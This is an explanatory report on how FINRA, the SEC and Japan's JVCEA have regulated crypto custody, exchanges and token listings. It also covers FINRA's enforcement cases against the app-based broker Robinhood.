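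Customers would also have been poorly protected if the broker failed. A 1970 law gives customers of a failed broker first claim on the securities it held for them, and lets each recover up to $500,000 if assets are missing. But the law defines securities more narrowly and excludes investment contracts that aren't registered with the SEC. A firm could therefore have to join FINRA because the token it sold was a security, while the token's owners had no right to compensation under the 1970 law.

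The staffs offered no way for a broker to hold tokens. They wrote that the circumstances in which it could do so "remain under discussion", and that their statement had no legal force. They were less concerned about brokers that never held the tokens, such as a firm that introduces a buyer to a seller and leaves the two to settle directly. The customer then has to look after the key or pay someone else to do it. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Withdraws Statement on Broker-Dealer Custody of Digital Asset Securities* (2025) concludes that the statement "effectively closed the door" to brokers that wanted to hold tokens themselves.

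Some firms proposed a workaround in which the issuer of a security, or its agent, would keep an ordinary master list of owners and the blockchain would carry only a courtesy copy. The staffs promised to consider the idea. According to Dechert's *A New Charter for Broker-Dealer Crypto Custody*, they gave no further guidance on it until the statement was withdrawn almost six years later.

### Asking members to report

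FINRA began by trying to find out what its members were doing with crypto. Its *Regulatory Notice 18-20*, published on July 6, 2018, encouraged each firm to report any current or planned crypto activity by the firm, its employees or its affiliates, including activity involving tokens that were not securities. Examples included trading, custody, mining (running the computers that maintain a blockchain) and accepting bitcoin from customers.

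FINRA could make its request broad because answering was voluntary. It could ask about affiliates that had never joined and businesses that did not involve securities, though it had little or no authority over either. Members' one binding obligation, which predated crypto, was to get FINRA's approval before making a material change to their business. Beyond that, FINRA relied on firms to come forward, and those with something to hide were presumably the least likely to do so.

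The request was to run until July 31, 2019. FINRA renewed it that month in *Regulatory Notice 19-24* (2019) and a year later in *Regulatory Notice 20-23* (2020). The fourth version, *Regulatory Notice 21-25*, dropped the annual cycle and asked members to report on an ongoing basis. FINRA could do all this without filing with the SEC, and could begin within weeks of deciding to. But over three years, the notices changed very little about what a crypto business could do.

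### Forty applications

Crypto companies that wanted to become brokers had to apply for FINRA membership, and many applications were delayed. By June 2019 more than 35 start-ups were waiting for a decision, some of them past FINRA's six-month deadline, according to Anderson (2019), in *Crypto Startups Face Regulatory Logjam*. A FINRA spokesman explained that the applications raised "new, complex issues". CoinDesk's *Stonewalled by FINRA, Up to 40 Crypto Securities Wait in Limbo* put the number at roughly 40 and the longest wait at 12 months. Some people in the industry suspected that FINRA was holding the applications at the SEC's request.

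There was no blanket ban, at least at the start. The Wealth Advisor names four trading systems that FINRA had already cleared to list tokens: OpenFinance, tZERO, SharesPost and Templum Markets. But the suspicion about the SEC is plausible even if it gave no secret instruction. FINRA could not rewrite the Customer Protection Rule, which belongs to the SEC, or safely approve a firm whose business might break it. The NFA had been able to write rules for retail forex while the CFTC could not, but FINRA had to judge crypto applicants under a rule that only the SEC could interpret with authority, and the SEC had not yet settled on an interpretation.

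That explains the delay for firms that wanted to hold tokens, but not for the others. In July 2019 the staffs wrote that business without custody raised less concern, yet the law firm Orrick saw no sign that FINRA would process those applications any sooner.

### The crypto-only broker

On December 23, 2020, the SEC created a category of special-purpose broker that could hold tokens that were securities without fear of SEC enforcement over the possession-or-control requirement. The position was to last five years, during which firms could develop better methods and the SEC could gain experience.

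The main condition barred the firm from almost all other business, including dealing in ordinary shares or bonds for customers, or in tokens that were not securities. The SEC wanted to keep a theft of tokens from hurting other customers. Suppose a broker with $40 million of its own capital holds $1 billion of customers' shares and $100 million of their tokens, and thieves copy the keys and take all the tokens. The firm cannot replace the $100 million, so it fails. The shares are still there and their owners have first claim on them, but they may have to wait for a trustee to sort out the accounts. If the firm had held only tokens, its failure would not have affected the owners of the shares. Separation does not protect the owners of the tokens, who now depend on a smaller firm with a single line of business.

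The other conditions concerned the firm's procedures. It had to assess each token's blockchain before accepting the token, and refuse tokens whose technology had serious known weaknesses. It had to protect its keys following industry best practices and plan for events such as an attacker taking control of the blockchain. It also had to warn customers that they might not be eligible for compensation. The SEC accepted these procedures even though a firm still could not prove that no one else had a copy of its keys.

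A further condition limited the business more. The special-purpose broker could hold only tokens that were securities and were either registered or validly exempt from registration, and it had to analyse in writing whether each token qualified. Bitcoin did not qualify because it was not a security, and many other tokens would not have qualified because their issuers denied that they were securities and had never registered them.

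FINRA decided who qualified, and it took a long time to say yes to anyone.

| Step | Date | Months after the SEC's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The SEC's terms take effect | April 27, 2021 | 4 |
| FINRA approves the first firm, Prometheum | May 17, 2023 | almost 29 |
| Prometheum obtains approval to clear and settle trades | December 2023 | almost 36 |
| FINRA and the SEC license the second firm, tZERO | September 10, 2024 | almost 45 |

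A letter to FINRA from Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2023) gives the date of Prometheum's first approval, and CoinDesk's *Prometheum Earns Final Regulatory Nod to Try Hand at Fully-Compliant Crypto* (2023) and Fortune (2024) give the later dates. Firms already in the queue in 2018 waited well over four years for a first custody approval. The law firm Gibson Dunn counts only two firms that ever registered as special-purpose brokers.

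Bloomberg's *Crypto startup gets special purpose broker-dealer license with SEC* (2023) noted that Prometheum could not support bitcoin despite its approval. In their letter that August, the House Republicans complained that the firm had served no customers, would not name the tokens it planned to handle and could not yet clear or settle trades. They asked why FINRA had chosen a firm with no operating history over the other applicants. They also suspected a political motive, because the approval came seven days after a hearing on new crypto legislation, and Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, cited the approval as evidence that existing law worked.

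The lawmakers who signed the letter were themselves preparing that legislation, and a gap of seven days is weak evidence for their theory. Their questions were more useful. They asked how many applications were pending, how many FINRA had denied, and which firms had submitted them. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell whether FINRA was rejecting weak firms or delaying sound ones.

### Checking the advertisements

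FINRA had an easier time applying Rule 2210, which did not depend on what a token was. The rule requires members' communications with the public to be fair, balanced and not misleading, whatever the product. In November 2022 FINRA began a targeted review of certain members that were actively promoting crypto to retail customers. Staff examined more than 500 items, including material about tokens that an affiliate or another company was selling. FINRA (2024) reported potential substantive violations in about 70% of them.

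Some of the material implied that tokens worked like cash. Some claimed or suggested that securities law protected buyers, or that they could get compensation if the firm failed. Other items left unclear whether the customer was dealing with the FINRA member or another company.

The 70% figure covers only firms that FINRA chose because they were promoting crypto, so it is not an estimate for the whole industry. FINRA also said in its press release that a few of these firms had distributed most of the problem items. The violations were only potential ones, which staff would go on to consider for possible enforcement. Even so, the review worked as supervision. FINRA needed no new rule and no decision about the legal status of any token, because it was reviewing its members' own advertising.

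### Crypto and the futures regulators

The futures regulators faced less dispute over definitions because the CFTC regards bitcoin as a commodity. Bitcoin futures have traded on Chicago exchanges since December 2017. A broker that handles them is an ordinary NFA member whose trades are backed by a clearinghouse, so the existing rules apply with little difficulty.

Most households, though, buy bitcoin outright. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC authority over other commodities that retail customers buy on leverage, much as Roth had asked, but a customer who pays the full price and receives the bitcoin has neither a futures contract nor a leveraged trade. The seller therefore does not have to register with the CFTC or join the NFA. The CFTC can sue the seller for fraud afterwards, which is roughly the power it had over currency dealers before 2008. The NFA had authority over bitcoin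 sellers only if they were members because of other business, such as futures brokerage.

### One app, two companies

An SRO supervises individual legal entities, even when customers see several of them as one brand. Robinhood, for example, sells shares through a FINRA member and crypto through a sister company that is not a member, and customers use the same phone app for both. State regulators license such crypto companies, but FINRA does not examine how they hold customers' assets, set their capital requirements or discipline their staff.

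The rules encouraged groups to adopt this arrangement. A sister company that dealt only in tokens it regarded as commodities had no duty to join FINRA. The SEC's 2020 terms also prevented a group from putting everything into one supervised firm, because a special-purpose broker could not sell ordinary shares. The SEC wanted to isolate the risk, but its terms made it more likely that the risk would end up in a company that FINRA could not inspect. The SEC's public file on special-purpose brokers lists a January 2024 meeting with Robinhood, so at least one large group with a crypto affiliate took some interest in the category.

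FINRA could still regulate its members' own conduct. Its advertising review covered members' promotion of their affiliates' tokens, and it told firms to make clear in their apps which company offered which product. Those labels help customers who read them, but they don't restrict what the affiliate does with customers' tokens.

### FTX

The worst failure was at FTX, a large crypto exchange in the Bahamas with a smaller American affiliate. Its main business was outside any SRO. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm, Alameda Research, use the money. A New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

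FTX took customers' assets and spent them, which is among the oldest offences in finance and the one the Customer Protection Rule exists to prevent. The technical puzzle about private keys had little to do with it. A rule requiring firms to keep customers' assets separate, with examiners to check, would have addressed the wrong far better than a perfect method for storing keys.

The FTX group owned a small FINRA member and LedgerX, a derivatives exchange and clearinghouse registered with the CFTC. LedgerX had kept its customers' assets separate, stayed solvent, and was sold in 2023. This is encouraging for supervision, though it is only one small company. Regulators could examine LedgerX closely and still learn nothing about the shortfall at FTX's main exchange, which shows how little supervising one entity reveals about its affiliates.

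FTX is weaker evidence that an American SRO would have prevented the loss. The main exchange was offshore and officially closed to Americans, so a law requiring every American crypto exchange to join an SRO would have covered only its smaller American sister company.

### The reversal of 2025

The SEC and FINRA staffs withdrew their 2019 custody statement on May 15, 2025, according to Free Writings' *SEC Division of Trading and Markets Releases FAQs on Crypto Asset Activities* (2025). On December 17, SEC staff (2025) announced that they would not object if any broker, including one with an ordinary business in shares, treated itself as possessing customers' crypto securities, provided it met certain conditions. The broker must assess the blockchain, be able to transfer the token, refuse tokens with serious known problems, protect the keys and plan for disruption. Its controls should ensure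 that nobody else, including an affiliate or the customer, can use the keys without its authorization.

The requirement to deal only in crypto was gone. Peirce, who according to Charltons Quantum had called the 2020 framework "virtually unusable", issued a statement on the change titled *No Longer Special* (Peirce (2025)). The staff noted that the remaining measures were generally a subset of the 2020 conditions, so existing special-purpose brokers already met them.

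The change covers only tokens that are securities, and it is a staff view without legal force. Latham & Watkins points out that staff explained how a broker can have "possession" of a token but not how it can have "control", the other way to satisfy the rule. A member that wants to start holding tokens still needs FINRA's approval for a material change of business under Rule 1017. FINRA last reviewed its guide for crypto applicants in January 2025, before the 2019 statement was withdrawn.

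### Caution or refusal

Defenders of the delay can point out that for nearly fifty years customers had generally got their assets back when a broker failed, a record the SEC and FINRA staffs were trying to protect. The staffs could not see how to maintain it for tokens, which a thief could take irreversibly by copying a private key. During the delay, approved brokers could not lose customers' tokens because FINRA had not approved any of them to hold tokens. When the crypto market crashed in 2022, no customers with ordinary brokerage accounts saw their broker fail because of a hacked token.

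Critics answer that customers bought tokens anyway, from companies such as FTX that did not have to wait for FINRA. These companies had no duty under the SEC's rule to separate customers' assets, no SRO examiners and no compensation scheme. A slow membership process holds back only the firms that apply, and those are the firms willing to accept supervision.

The critics probably overstate the difference that faster approvals would have made. FINRA could not have admitted any firm to hold bitcoin as a security, so the largest part of the market would have stayed outside its supervision even if it had approved every application within six months. Any estimate of how many customers would have moved to a supervised firm for the remaining tokens is a guess.

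Caution was also much easier to justify in some years than in others. In 2019 the custody problem was real and the SEC had not said how to solve it, so it was reasonable for FINRA to hold back firms that wanted custody, but less so to hold back firms that did not. The SEC set its terms in December 2020, yet FINRA took more than two years to approve anyone under them. That delay looks worse because in 2025 SEC staff accepted a shorter list of the same measures from any broker. There was still no way to prove that a key has no copies. Custody methods and brokers' experience with them may well have matured in those five years, but the SEC's change of leadership seems the more likely reason for the relaxation.

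The SEC's five-year trial was too narrow to show much about whether brokers could hold tokens safely. Only two firms took part, one of them approved in the fourth year, so the SEC had little evidence for either keeping the restrictions or lifting them.

### What Congress has not done

Neither agency can require a company that sells only non-security tokens, for cash, to join an SRO, but Congress could. Its main attempt, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), would have set the first federal rules for the crypto industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). On September 15, 2026, senators voted 49 to 50 on a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes the motion needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

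Cynthia Lummis, the Republican chair of the Senate's digital assets subcommittee, said the Democrats who opposed the motion had rejected custody standards for digital commodity exchanges. The Senate never voted on the custody provisions themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

The current text of the CLARITY Act lapses if the Senate does not advance it by January 3, 2027. One industry executive, Joseph Chalom of Sharplink, expects the bill to remain stalled until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026). Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026). Japan has a separate self-regulator for its crypto exchanges, but in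 the United States in December 2026, a company can sell bitcoin to households for cash without belonging to FINRA, the NFA or any other SRO.

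## Japan's separate self-regulator for crypto exchanges

Japan's crypto exchanges founded their own SRO, the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association (JVCEA), in 2018, and the government recognized it within seven months. The JVCEA could write rules for exchanges from the start, and no older kind of member could outvote them. American regulators, by contrast, had been trying to fit crypto into rules written for brokers. A separate body was less unusual in Japan, where securities brokers, investment trusts and financial futures firms each already had an association.

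### The law and the Coincheck theft

Japan's parliament had settled the question that held up FINRA. In 2016 it amended the Payment Services Act to cover any electronic token that people can use to pay members of the public and trade with them, or can swap for such a token, whether or not buyers hoped for a profit. From April 2017, firms that exchanged these tokens for customers had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial regulator, check customers' identities, explain the risks and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Parliament acted after international pressure over money laundering and the collapse of a Japanese exchange, according to 金融審議会's *暗号資産制度に関するワーキング・グループ 報告* (2025), the report of a working group that advises the government on crypto law.

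Firms already in business, including Coincheck, could keep operating while the FSA considered their applications. In January 2018, thieves stole about ¥58 billion (roughly $530 million) of a token called NEM from Coincheck, which had stored it in a "hot wallet", with the private keys on a system connected to the internet. Coincheck repaid its customers from its own funds.

On March 1, five weeks after the theft, the sixteen exchanges already registered signed an agreement to regulate themselves. TokenPost's *Japan's FSA officially recognizes crypto exchange group JVCEA as self-regulatory body* (2018) describes the aim as restoring confidence in the market. According to JVCEA (2018), all sixteen had joined the association by April 23, its board approved provisional rules on July 30, and it applied for recognition on August 2. While the FSA was considering the application, thieves took about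 ¥7 billion from Zaif, an exchange run by one of the founding members. The FSA recognized the association on October 24, and its rules took effect the same day.

The association's founders were all exchanges already registered with the FSA. Coincheck, whose failure had prompted them to organize, had not yet registered and joined later.

### What the association can do to members

The association can make rules, investigate whether members follow them, and issue guidance and recommendations. It also handles customers' complaints. According to cryptonewz's *Japanese Crypto Exchange Group Gets Legal Status to Self-Regulate* (2018), recognition lets it act against members that break its rules. But an exchange needs registration to do business, and only the FSA can suspend or cancel that registration, so expulsion from the association is a weaker threat than expulsion from FINRA.

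Parliament indirectly strengthened the association with a 2019 amendment, which took effect in May 2020 and stopped exchanges from avoiding the association's rules by not joining. Membership is still voluntary, but the FSA must refuse to register an exchange that stays outside unless it adopts equivalent internal rules and has the means to follow them.

### Keeping coins offline

The association's first rules limited how much of customers' crypto a member could keep online. Members had to keep the rest in "cold wallets", with the keys on devices not connected to the internet. The 2019 amendment made cold storage a legal duty, and the regulations under it let an exchange keep at most 5% of customers' crypto online. The exchange must also own tokens of the same type and quantity as those it keeps online for customers, which it can use to repay them after a theft.

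For example, an exchange that holds ¥100 billion of customers' bitcoin can keep up to ¥5 billion of it online if it also owns ¥5 billion of its own bitcoin. If thieves take all the online coins, the exchange can replace them. The exchange only has to limit what a copied key could take and hold enough to cover the loss. It does not have to prove that nobody has copied its keys, which was the problem that stalled American custody. The law required no such reserve for the other ¥95 billion, on the assumption that offline coins were much harder to steal.

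### Limits on borrowed trading

Some exchanges also let customers trade with leverage. The association capped it at 4 to 1, and the government lowered the limit to 2 to 1 when the 2019 amendment took effect. Bitcoin lost more than a third of its value in a single day in March 2020, which would have wiped out a customer's deposit at 4 to 1 but not at 2 to 1.

The association first set limits on storage and leverage, and the government later imposed stricter ones by law. The exchanges had written limits that were acceptable to themselves. The legal limits also applied to exchanges outside the association.

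### Screening each new token

Before a Japanese exchange lists a token, it must review the token and fill in a standard summary for the association to check. 金融庁's *事務局説明資料（暗号資産に係る規制の見直しについて）* (2025), a set of slides by FSA staff, lists what the summary must cover, including who issued the token, how many can exist, who maintains the record of ownership, and any past software faults or cyberattacks. The exchange must also notify the FSA before listing the token. Until May 2020, it could do so afterwards. Once the token is listed, the exchange must keep the summary up to date and give customers 30 days' notice before it drops the token.

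If an issuer is selling a new token to raise money, the association also reviews whether the issuer's business plan is realistic. The issuer must say how it will spend the money and report on its progress at least every three months. Sales to large professional investors are exempt from screening, but the exchange must tell buyers that nobody has screened the token. The token must also be locked so that buyers cannot transfer it to the public.

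The association has approved 105 tokens since 2020, and about a fifth did not go forward, according to *金融審議会、第3回「暗号資産制度に関するWG」を開催*, a news item from the exchange bitbank. Approval was therefore not automatic, but the figure does not separate rejections from cases where the exchange gave up.

Exchanges complained that the process was slow, partly because each had to go through it even for tokens that others already sold. In March 2022 the association introduced a "green list" of tokens that members could add without a full review. A token qualified if at least three members already handled it, at least one of them had done so for six months, and the association had attached no special conditions to it. That October, cryptonewz's *Japanese Crypto Self-Regulatory Body to Loosen Token Vetting Process* (2022) relayed a Bloomberg report that the association planned to ease screening further for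 tokens already known in Japan, and might scrap advance screening more widely by March 2024. By then, screening was faster but still in place.

The green list saves repeated work, but it depends on the quality of the earlier reviews. Three exchanges may all have listed a token because customers were asking for it, which is little evidence that the token is safe.

Most new tokens sold through Japanese exchanges now trade far below their sale price, according to the FSA's slides. In some cases, the terms of a sale changed after the association had checked them. Screening cannot fully prevent these problems, because an issuer has little financial reason to keep its promises once it has its money. The working group therefore recommended limiting how much each person can invest when no auditor has checked the issuer's accounts. It suggested following the limits for buying shares through crowdfunding,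 which start at ¥500,000 (a little over $3,000). But at least nine in ten buyers in past token sales spent no more than that, so the limit would protect only the few who spent more.

### The warning of 2022

In July 2022, the Financial Times reported that the FSA had given the association an "extremely stern warning" over poor governance and delays in writing anti-money-laundering rules. cryptonewz's *Japan's Self-Regulatory Project in Peril as Financial Regulator Reprimands Crypto Advocacy Group* (2022), which relays the report, describes a growing rift between the regulator and the association. The exchanges complained mainly about delays in approving tokens. The association was short of staff, which could easily have slowed both its rule-writing and its token approvals.

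Parliament wrote one important anti-money-laundering requirement into law that same year. Since June 2023, an exchange that sends crypto for a customer has had to tell the receiving exchange who the sender and recipient are. The change followed international recommendations, so the association's delays may not be why parliament stepped in.

The association sped up its screening, but concerns about its governance persisted. In November 2025, FSA staff were still calling for it to recruit more people and strengthen its finances. They also wanted stronger audits of members, a ban on the association's staff trading or holding crypto, and a rule keeping employees on loan from member exchanges out of decisions on individual tokens. Those employees could otherwise help judge a token that a competitor wants to list, or learn about a listing before the public does.

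Later that month, in a joint presentation, *第6回暗号資産制度に関するWG説明資料* (2025), the association (JVCEA) and two industry groups (JBA and JCBA) promised stronger screening, reserves against theft and a stronger association. They were addressing a panel that was about to recommend new legislation, and their promises closely matched what the FSA had just asked for.

### The DMM Bitcoin theft

On May 31, 2024, thieves took about 4,500 bitcoin, worth ¥48 billion (roughly $305 million), from DMM Bitcoin. The exchange was a founding member of the association and had been subject to its rules from the start. American and Japanese police blamed North Korean hackers. They said a hacker posing as a recruiter had tricked an employee of Ginco, which supplied DMM's wallet software, and that the hackers had then probably used the employee's access to alter a genuine DMM transaction.

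Keeping keys offline does not prevent this kind of theft, because the exchange itself approves the fraudulent transfer. The association also had no authority over Ginco, which held no customers' crypto and so did not have to register as an exchange. An SRO for exchanges could only make its members choose and supervise their suppliers carefully. DMM seems to have done this badly. That September the FSA ordered it to improve after finding serious weaknesses in how it managed system risk, which the association's checks had not corrected.

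Customers got their bitcoin back because other companies in the DMM group put up the money. DMM Bitcoin then closed and transferred its accounts to another exchange in March 2025. A small exchange without a wealthy parent company could not have replaced ¥48 billion, and the reserve required by law covered only coins held online.

The working group recommended closing both gaps by law. Exchanges would have to build up reserves, or possibly buy insurance, against the theft of offline coins too. Suppliers of important wallet systems would have to notify the government, keep their systems secure and accept inspections. Exchanges could use only suppliers that had done so. The group also concluded that start-ups could not be expected to fend off hostile states alone, and called for more government help and more information sharing across the industry.

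### FTX's customers in Japan

FTX had entered Japan by buying a registered exchange, which it renamed FTX Japan. As the parent group collapsed in November 2022, the FSA ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan's customers began withdrawing their money and crypto in February 2023, while most of FTX's customers elsewhere waited until 2025 for their first payments.

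Legislation deserves most of the credit. The 2016 law made FTX Japan keep customers' assets separate, and the 2019 amendment made it keep most of their crypto offline. The FSA's power to order that the assets stay in Japan came from the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, the country's main securities law, which applied because FTX Japan also offered derivatives. The FSA could not have given that order to an exchange that offered no derivatives. Parliament closed this gap in June 2025 by letting the FSA give the same order to any crypto exchange.

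The association's rules and inspections may have helped FTX Japan keep its assets in order, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the law. The association had no power of its own to stop the parent company from moving the assets abroad.

### Crypto under the securities law

By October 2025, Japanese exchanges had more than 13 million accounts holding over ¥5 trillion. In one survey, about 87% of customers said they had bought crypto hoping its price would rise over the long term. The FSA was receiving more than 350 complaints and inquiries a month, mostly about fraudulent investment offers. The working group concluded that crypto had become an investment and that the law should treat it as one.

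On July 15, 2026, parliament moved crypto from the Payment Services Act to the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act, as AsiaOne's *Japan to recognise cryptocurrency as 'financial assets', NHK says* (2026) reported. The new rules will take effect within a year of the law's publication. According to *日本國會通過法案，將加密貨幣歸類為金融商品* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, the rules ban insider trading and require token issuers to publish information every year. The maximum prison sentence for running an unregistered exchange will rise from three years to ten. Existing exchanges will have six months after the law takes effect to apply for registration under it.

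Crypto did not have to be classified as a security. The working group had recommended a separate category for it, because most tokens give their holders no legal right to dividends or a share of a company's assets.

The association keeps its place, but more of its rules become law. The working group wanted parliament to take over those that apply broadly and leave the association the details that must change with the technology. It also wanted to give the association several new or larger jobs:

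- Exchanges would have to consult it before listing any token. An independent committee or body within the association would do the screening, and could hire outside experts.
- Its website would bring together the information that issuers and exchanges publish about each token, and would be one of the few places where an announcement counts as public under the insider-trading ban.
- It would collect members' trading data and look for market manipulation.

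The association has struggled to find people with the skills these jobs need. In *暗号資産制度WG報告と今後の注目点*, an analysis for the Daiwa Institute of Research, 森 (2026) identified the association's capacity as one of the main things to watch. One view within the working group was that regulators should decide which improvements the association must finish before the law takes effect and let the rest follow later.

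## App-based brokers, 2019 to 2026

App-based brokers sold shares to the public, so there was no question that they belonged in FINRA. They needed the same licence as other brokers and had to follow the same rules from their first trade. But many of those rules were written for brokers that employed salespeople, and these firms had replaced salespeople with software.

Robinhood, the best-known app-based broker, opened its app to the public in 2015. Customers chose their own trades and paid no commission, and software decided whether to approve their accounts. According to Seward & Kissel's *FINRA Settles with Robinhood for Record Fine* (2021), the firm earned most of its revenue from payment for order flow, the payments brokers receive from market makers for sending them customers' orders. Market makers are trading firms that take the other side of the public's trades.

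A broker paid this way earns more when its customers trade more, as the old commission broker did. The commission broker's salespeople telephoned customers with ideas, while an app encourages trading through its design. Robinhood sent notifications about price moves, listed the most popular stocks, let new customers uncover a free share by scratching a picture of a lottery ticket, and until 2021 marked some trades with confetti. Regulators call such features digital engagement practices, though critics usually call them gamification.

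### The recommendation hook

A broker's strictest duty to a household applies only when the broker recommends an investment, a strategy or a type of account. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, the broker must then act in the customer's best interest. FINRA enforces this duty. Its older rule, which required a broker's advice to be suitable for the customer, also applied only to recommendations.

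Two routine cases show how the duty applies. FINRA (2025) fined Cova Capital Partners $30,000 for recommending three private share offerings without properly checking them. In one, Cova had not confirmed that the seller had any right to the shares. Weeks later FINRA ordered Robert W. Baird to repay about $558,000 because salespeople at a firm Baird had acquired recommended accounts that charged customers for services they were already getting. The duty would not have applied if those customers had found the same accounts on an app's menu and opened them unprompted.

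An automated message can count as a recommendation. In 2001 the NASD told online brokers that this was more likely if the message read as a call to buy or sell, and if the broker had tailored it to the customer. A notification urging one customer to buy a particular stock, chosen from her past trades, would count, but a page showing everyone the day's biggest risers generally would not.

An app's display can influence what customers buy. Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz found in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022) that Robinhood's customers concentrated their buying in fewer stocks than other retail investors did, partly because the app displayed so little information. The stocks they bought most heavily on a given day underperformed by an average of 4.7% over the next 20 days. A broker's best-interest duty prohibits it from recommending so many trades that the costs deplete the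 account, but does not limit how often customers trade on their own initiative.

### Orders sent to the firms that paid

FINRA based its December 2019 case against Robinhood on a duty the firm could not avoid. A broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for each customer's order, whether or not it recommended the trade. FINRA found that from October 2016 to November 2017, Robinhood had sent customers' share orders to four firms, all of which paid for them.

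An invented example shows the conflict. Suppose a market maker can give up $2 on an order and still make a profit. It can give the customer the whole $2 as a better price, which leaves the broker nothing, or it can pay the broker $1.50 and give the customer 50 cents. The commission is zero either way, so the customer has no obvious sign of the difference.

Robinhood's best-execution committee had compared only the four trading firms that were already paying Robinhood for its customers' orders. Its reviews also left out several types of orders, totaling hundreds of thousands a month. FINRA fined Robinhood $1.25 million and required it to hire an independent consultant, but announced no repayment to customers. A year later, the SEC fined Robinhood $65 million in a separate case. That case covered a longer period and also charged the firm with misleading customers about how it made money. The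 SEC estimated that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million more than they had saved in commissions.

### The 2021 case

On June 30, 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $12.6 million, the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed. The total was just over 7% of the 2020 revenue of Robinhood's parent company. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges.

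The software that approved customers for options trading was one of the main problems. An option is a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. It can lose all its value within days, and a customer who sells options can lose far more than they received for them. FINRA's options rule therefore requires a broker to check a customer's finances, experience and aims before allowing any options trading, even if nobody recommends a trade. From December 2017, Robinhood used programs it called "option account approval bots" for these checks, with little human oversight.

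Robinhood's bots often approved customers for options trading despite inconsistent or illogical answers. For example, a 19-year-old who claims five years of options trading has probably made a mistake or a false claim, and a conscientious manager would ask about it. According to FINRA, Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet the firm's own criteria or whose accounts showed other warning signs.

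The app also gave customers false information, including about how much cash they had and whether they could trade on margin (with money borrowed from the broker). Some saw negative cash balances that were wrong. Such a balance can look believable to a customer who trades options, who may sell one option and buy a second to limit the possible loss. If somebody exercises the first option before the customer has used the second, the account can briefly show a debt of hundreds of thousands of dollars, even though the customer can lose only a few thousand.

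A Robinhood customer who had turned margin off took his own life in June 2020. The firm had shown him an inaccurate negative balance, and he left a note saying he did not understand how he could have bought securities on margin. Thousands of other customers lost more than $7 million in total because of the firm's misstatements. FINRA's long-standing ban on misleading communications covered these failures, so FINRA did not have to show that anyone had made a recommendation.

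On March 2 and 3, 2020, during some of the most volatile trading in years, Robinhood's website and app shut down and customers could not reach their accounts. The firm did not use its emergency plan because it covered only events that affected the firm's physical location. Such a plan suits a brokerage with branches, which has to worry about fires and floods, but Robinhood's whole business depended on its software. The firm had to repay more than $5 million to customers who lost money in the outages.

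Robinhood also failed to report tens of thousands of written complaints to FINRA between January 2018 and December 2020, mainly because its policy exempted whole categories of complaints from reporting. Some were about the false information and outages that FINRA later punished, so FINRA lost an early warning of those problems.

Jessica Hopper, then FINRA's head of enforcement, said that the rules bound every member "regardless of their size or business model". The case partly supports her. FINRA needed no new rule to punish an unfamiliar kind of firm, because existing rules already imposed duties on any member that opened options accounts, communicated with customers, ran a trading system or received complaints. But its announcement included no charges over notifications, lists of popular stocks or confetti.

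### The 2025 case

In March 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood's two brokerage companies another $26 million and ordered $3.75 million in restitution over a practice called collaring, which Robinhood had not explained accurately. When a customer ordered shares at the market price, Robinhood added a price limit, generally up to 5% away from a reference price. If a stock was at $100, an order to buy could become an order to buy at no more than $105. The limit protected customers from unexpected prices, but if the price jumped past it the order failed, and customers who tried again sometimes paid more.

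Willkie's *FINRA announces $29.5 million settlement with Robinhood to resolve AML program deficiencies* (2025) reports that more than 8.7 million collared orders failed between August 2016 and June 2021. Losses averaged about 43 cents per failed order. Few customers would bring a case over that amount, so an examiner who can review all the orders together helps them more than a right to sue.

Other findings concerned controls that had not kept up with the firm's growth. By January 2020 Robinhood was handling nearly a million trades a day, with two full-time analysts and one supervisor to review alerts about suspicious trading, according to SteelEye's *Robinhood Fine*. Staff had suspended one surveillance report in 2018 because the file was too large to open. In less than two years Robinhood's automated identity checks approved about 14 million accounts. A later review flagged some two million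 of them for a closer look, and the firm closed more than 100,000 because it could not verify the customers.

GRIP's *FINRA fines Robinhood $26m for over a dozen rules violations* lists 25 provisions that FINRA cited, most of them about reporting trades, keeping records and supervising the business. Neither Regulation Best Interest nor FINRA's suitability rule is on the list.

| Settlement | Period of the conduct | Fine | Repaid to customers | From first violation to penalty |
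|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | October 2016 to November 2017 | $1.25 million | none announced | 3 years 2 months |
| June 2021 | September 2016 to February 2021 | $57 million | $12.6 million | 4 years 9 months |
| March 2025 | May 2014 to September 2023 | $26 million | $3.75 million | 10 years 10 months |

The last column makes FINRA look slower than it was, because a settlement that covers many violations has to wait for the investigation of the latest ones. FINRA penalized Robinhood for the March 2020 outages within 16 months. But it did not settle the collaring disclosure charges until more than three years after the disclosures improved. By then Robinhood could easily afford the penalty, as the 2025 fine and restitution came to about 1% of its parent's 2024 revenue.

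### GameStop

In January 2021, Reddit users urged one another to buy shares in GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, and the price rose from about $20 to almost $350 in roughly two weeks. On the morning of January 28, Robinhood stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks but let them sell. Several other brokers also imposed restrictions. Many customers believed that Robinhood was protecting the hedge funds that had bet against GameStop.

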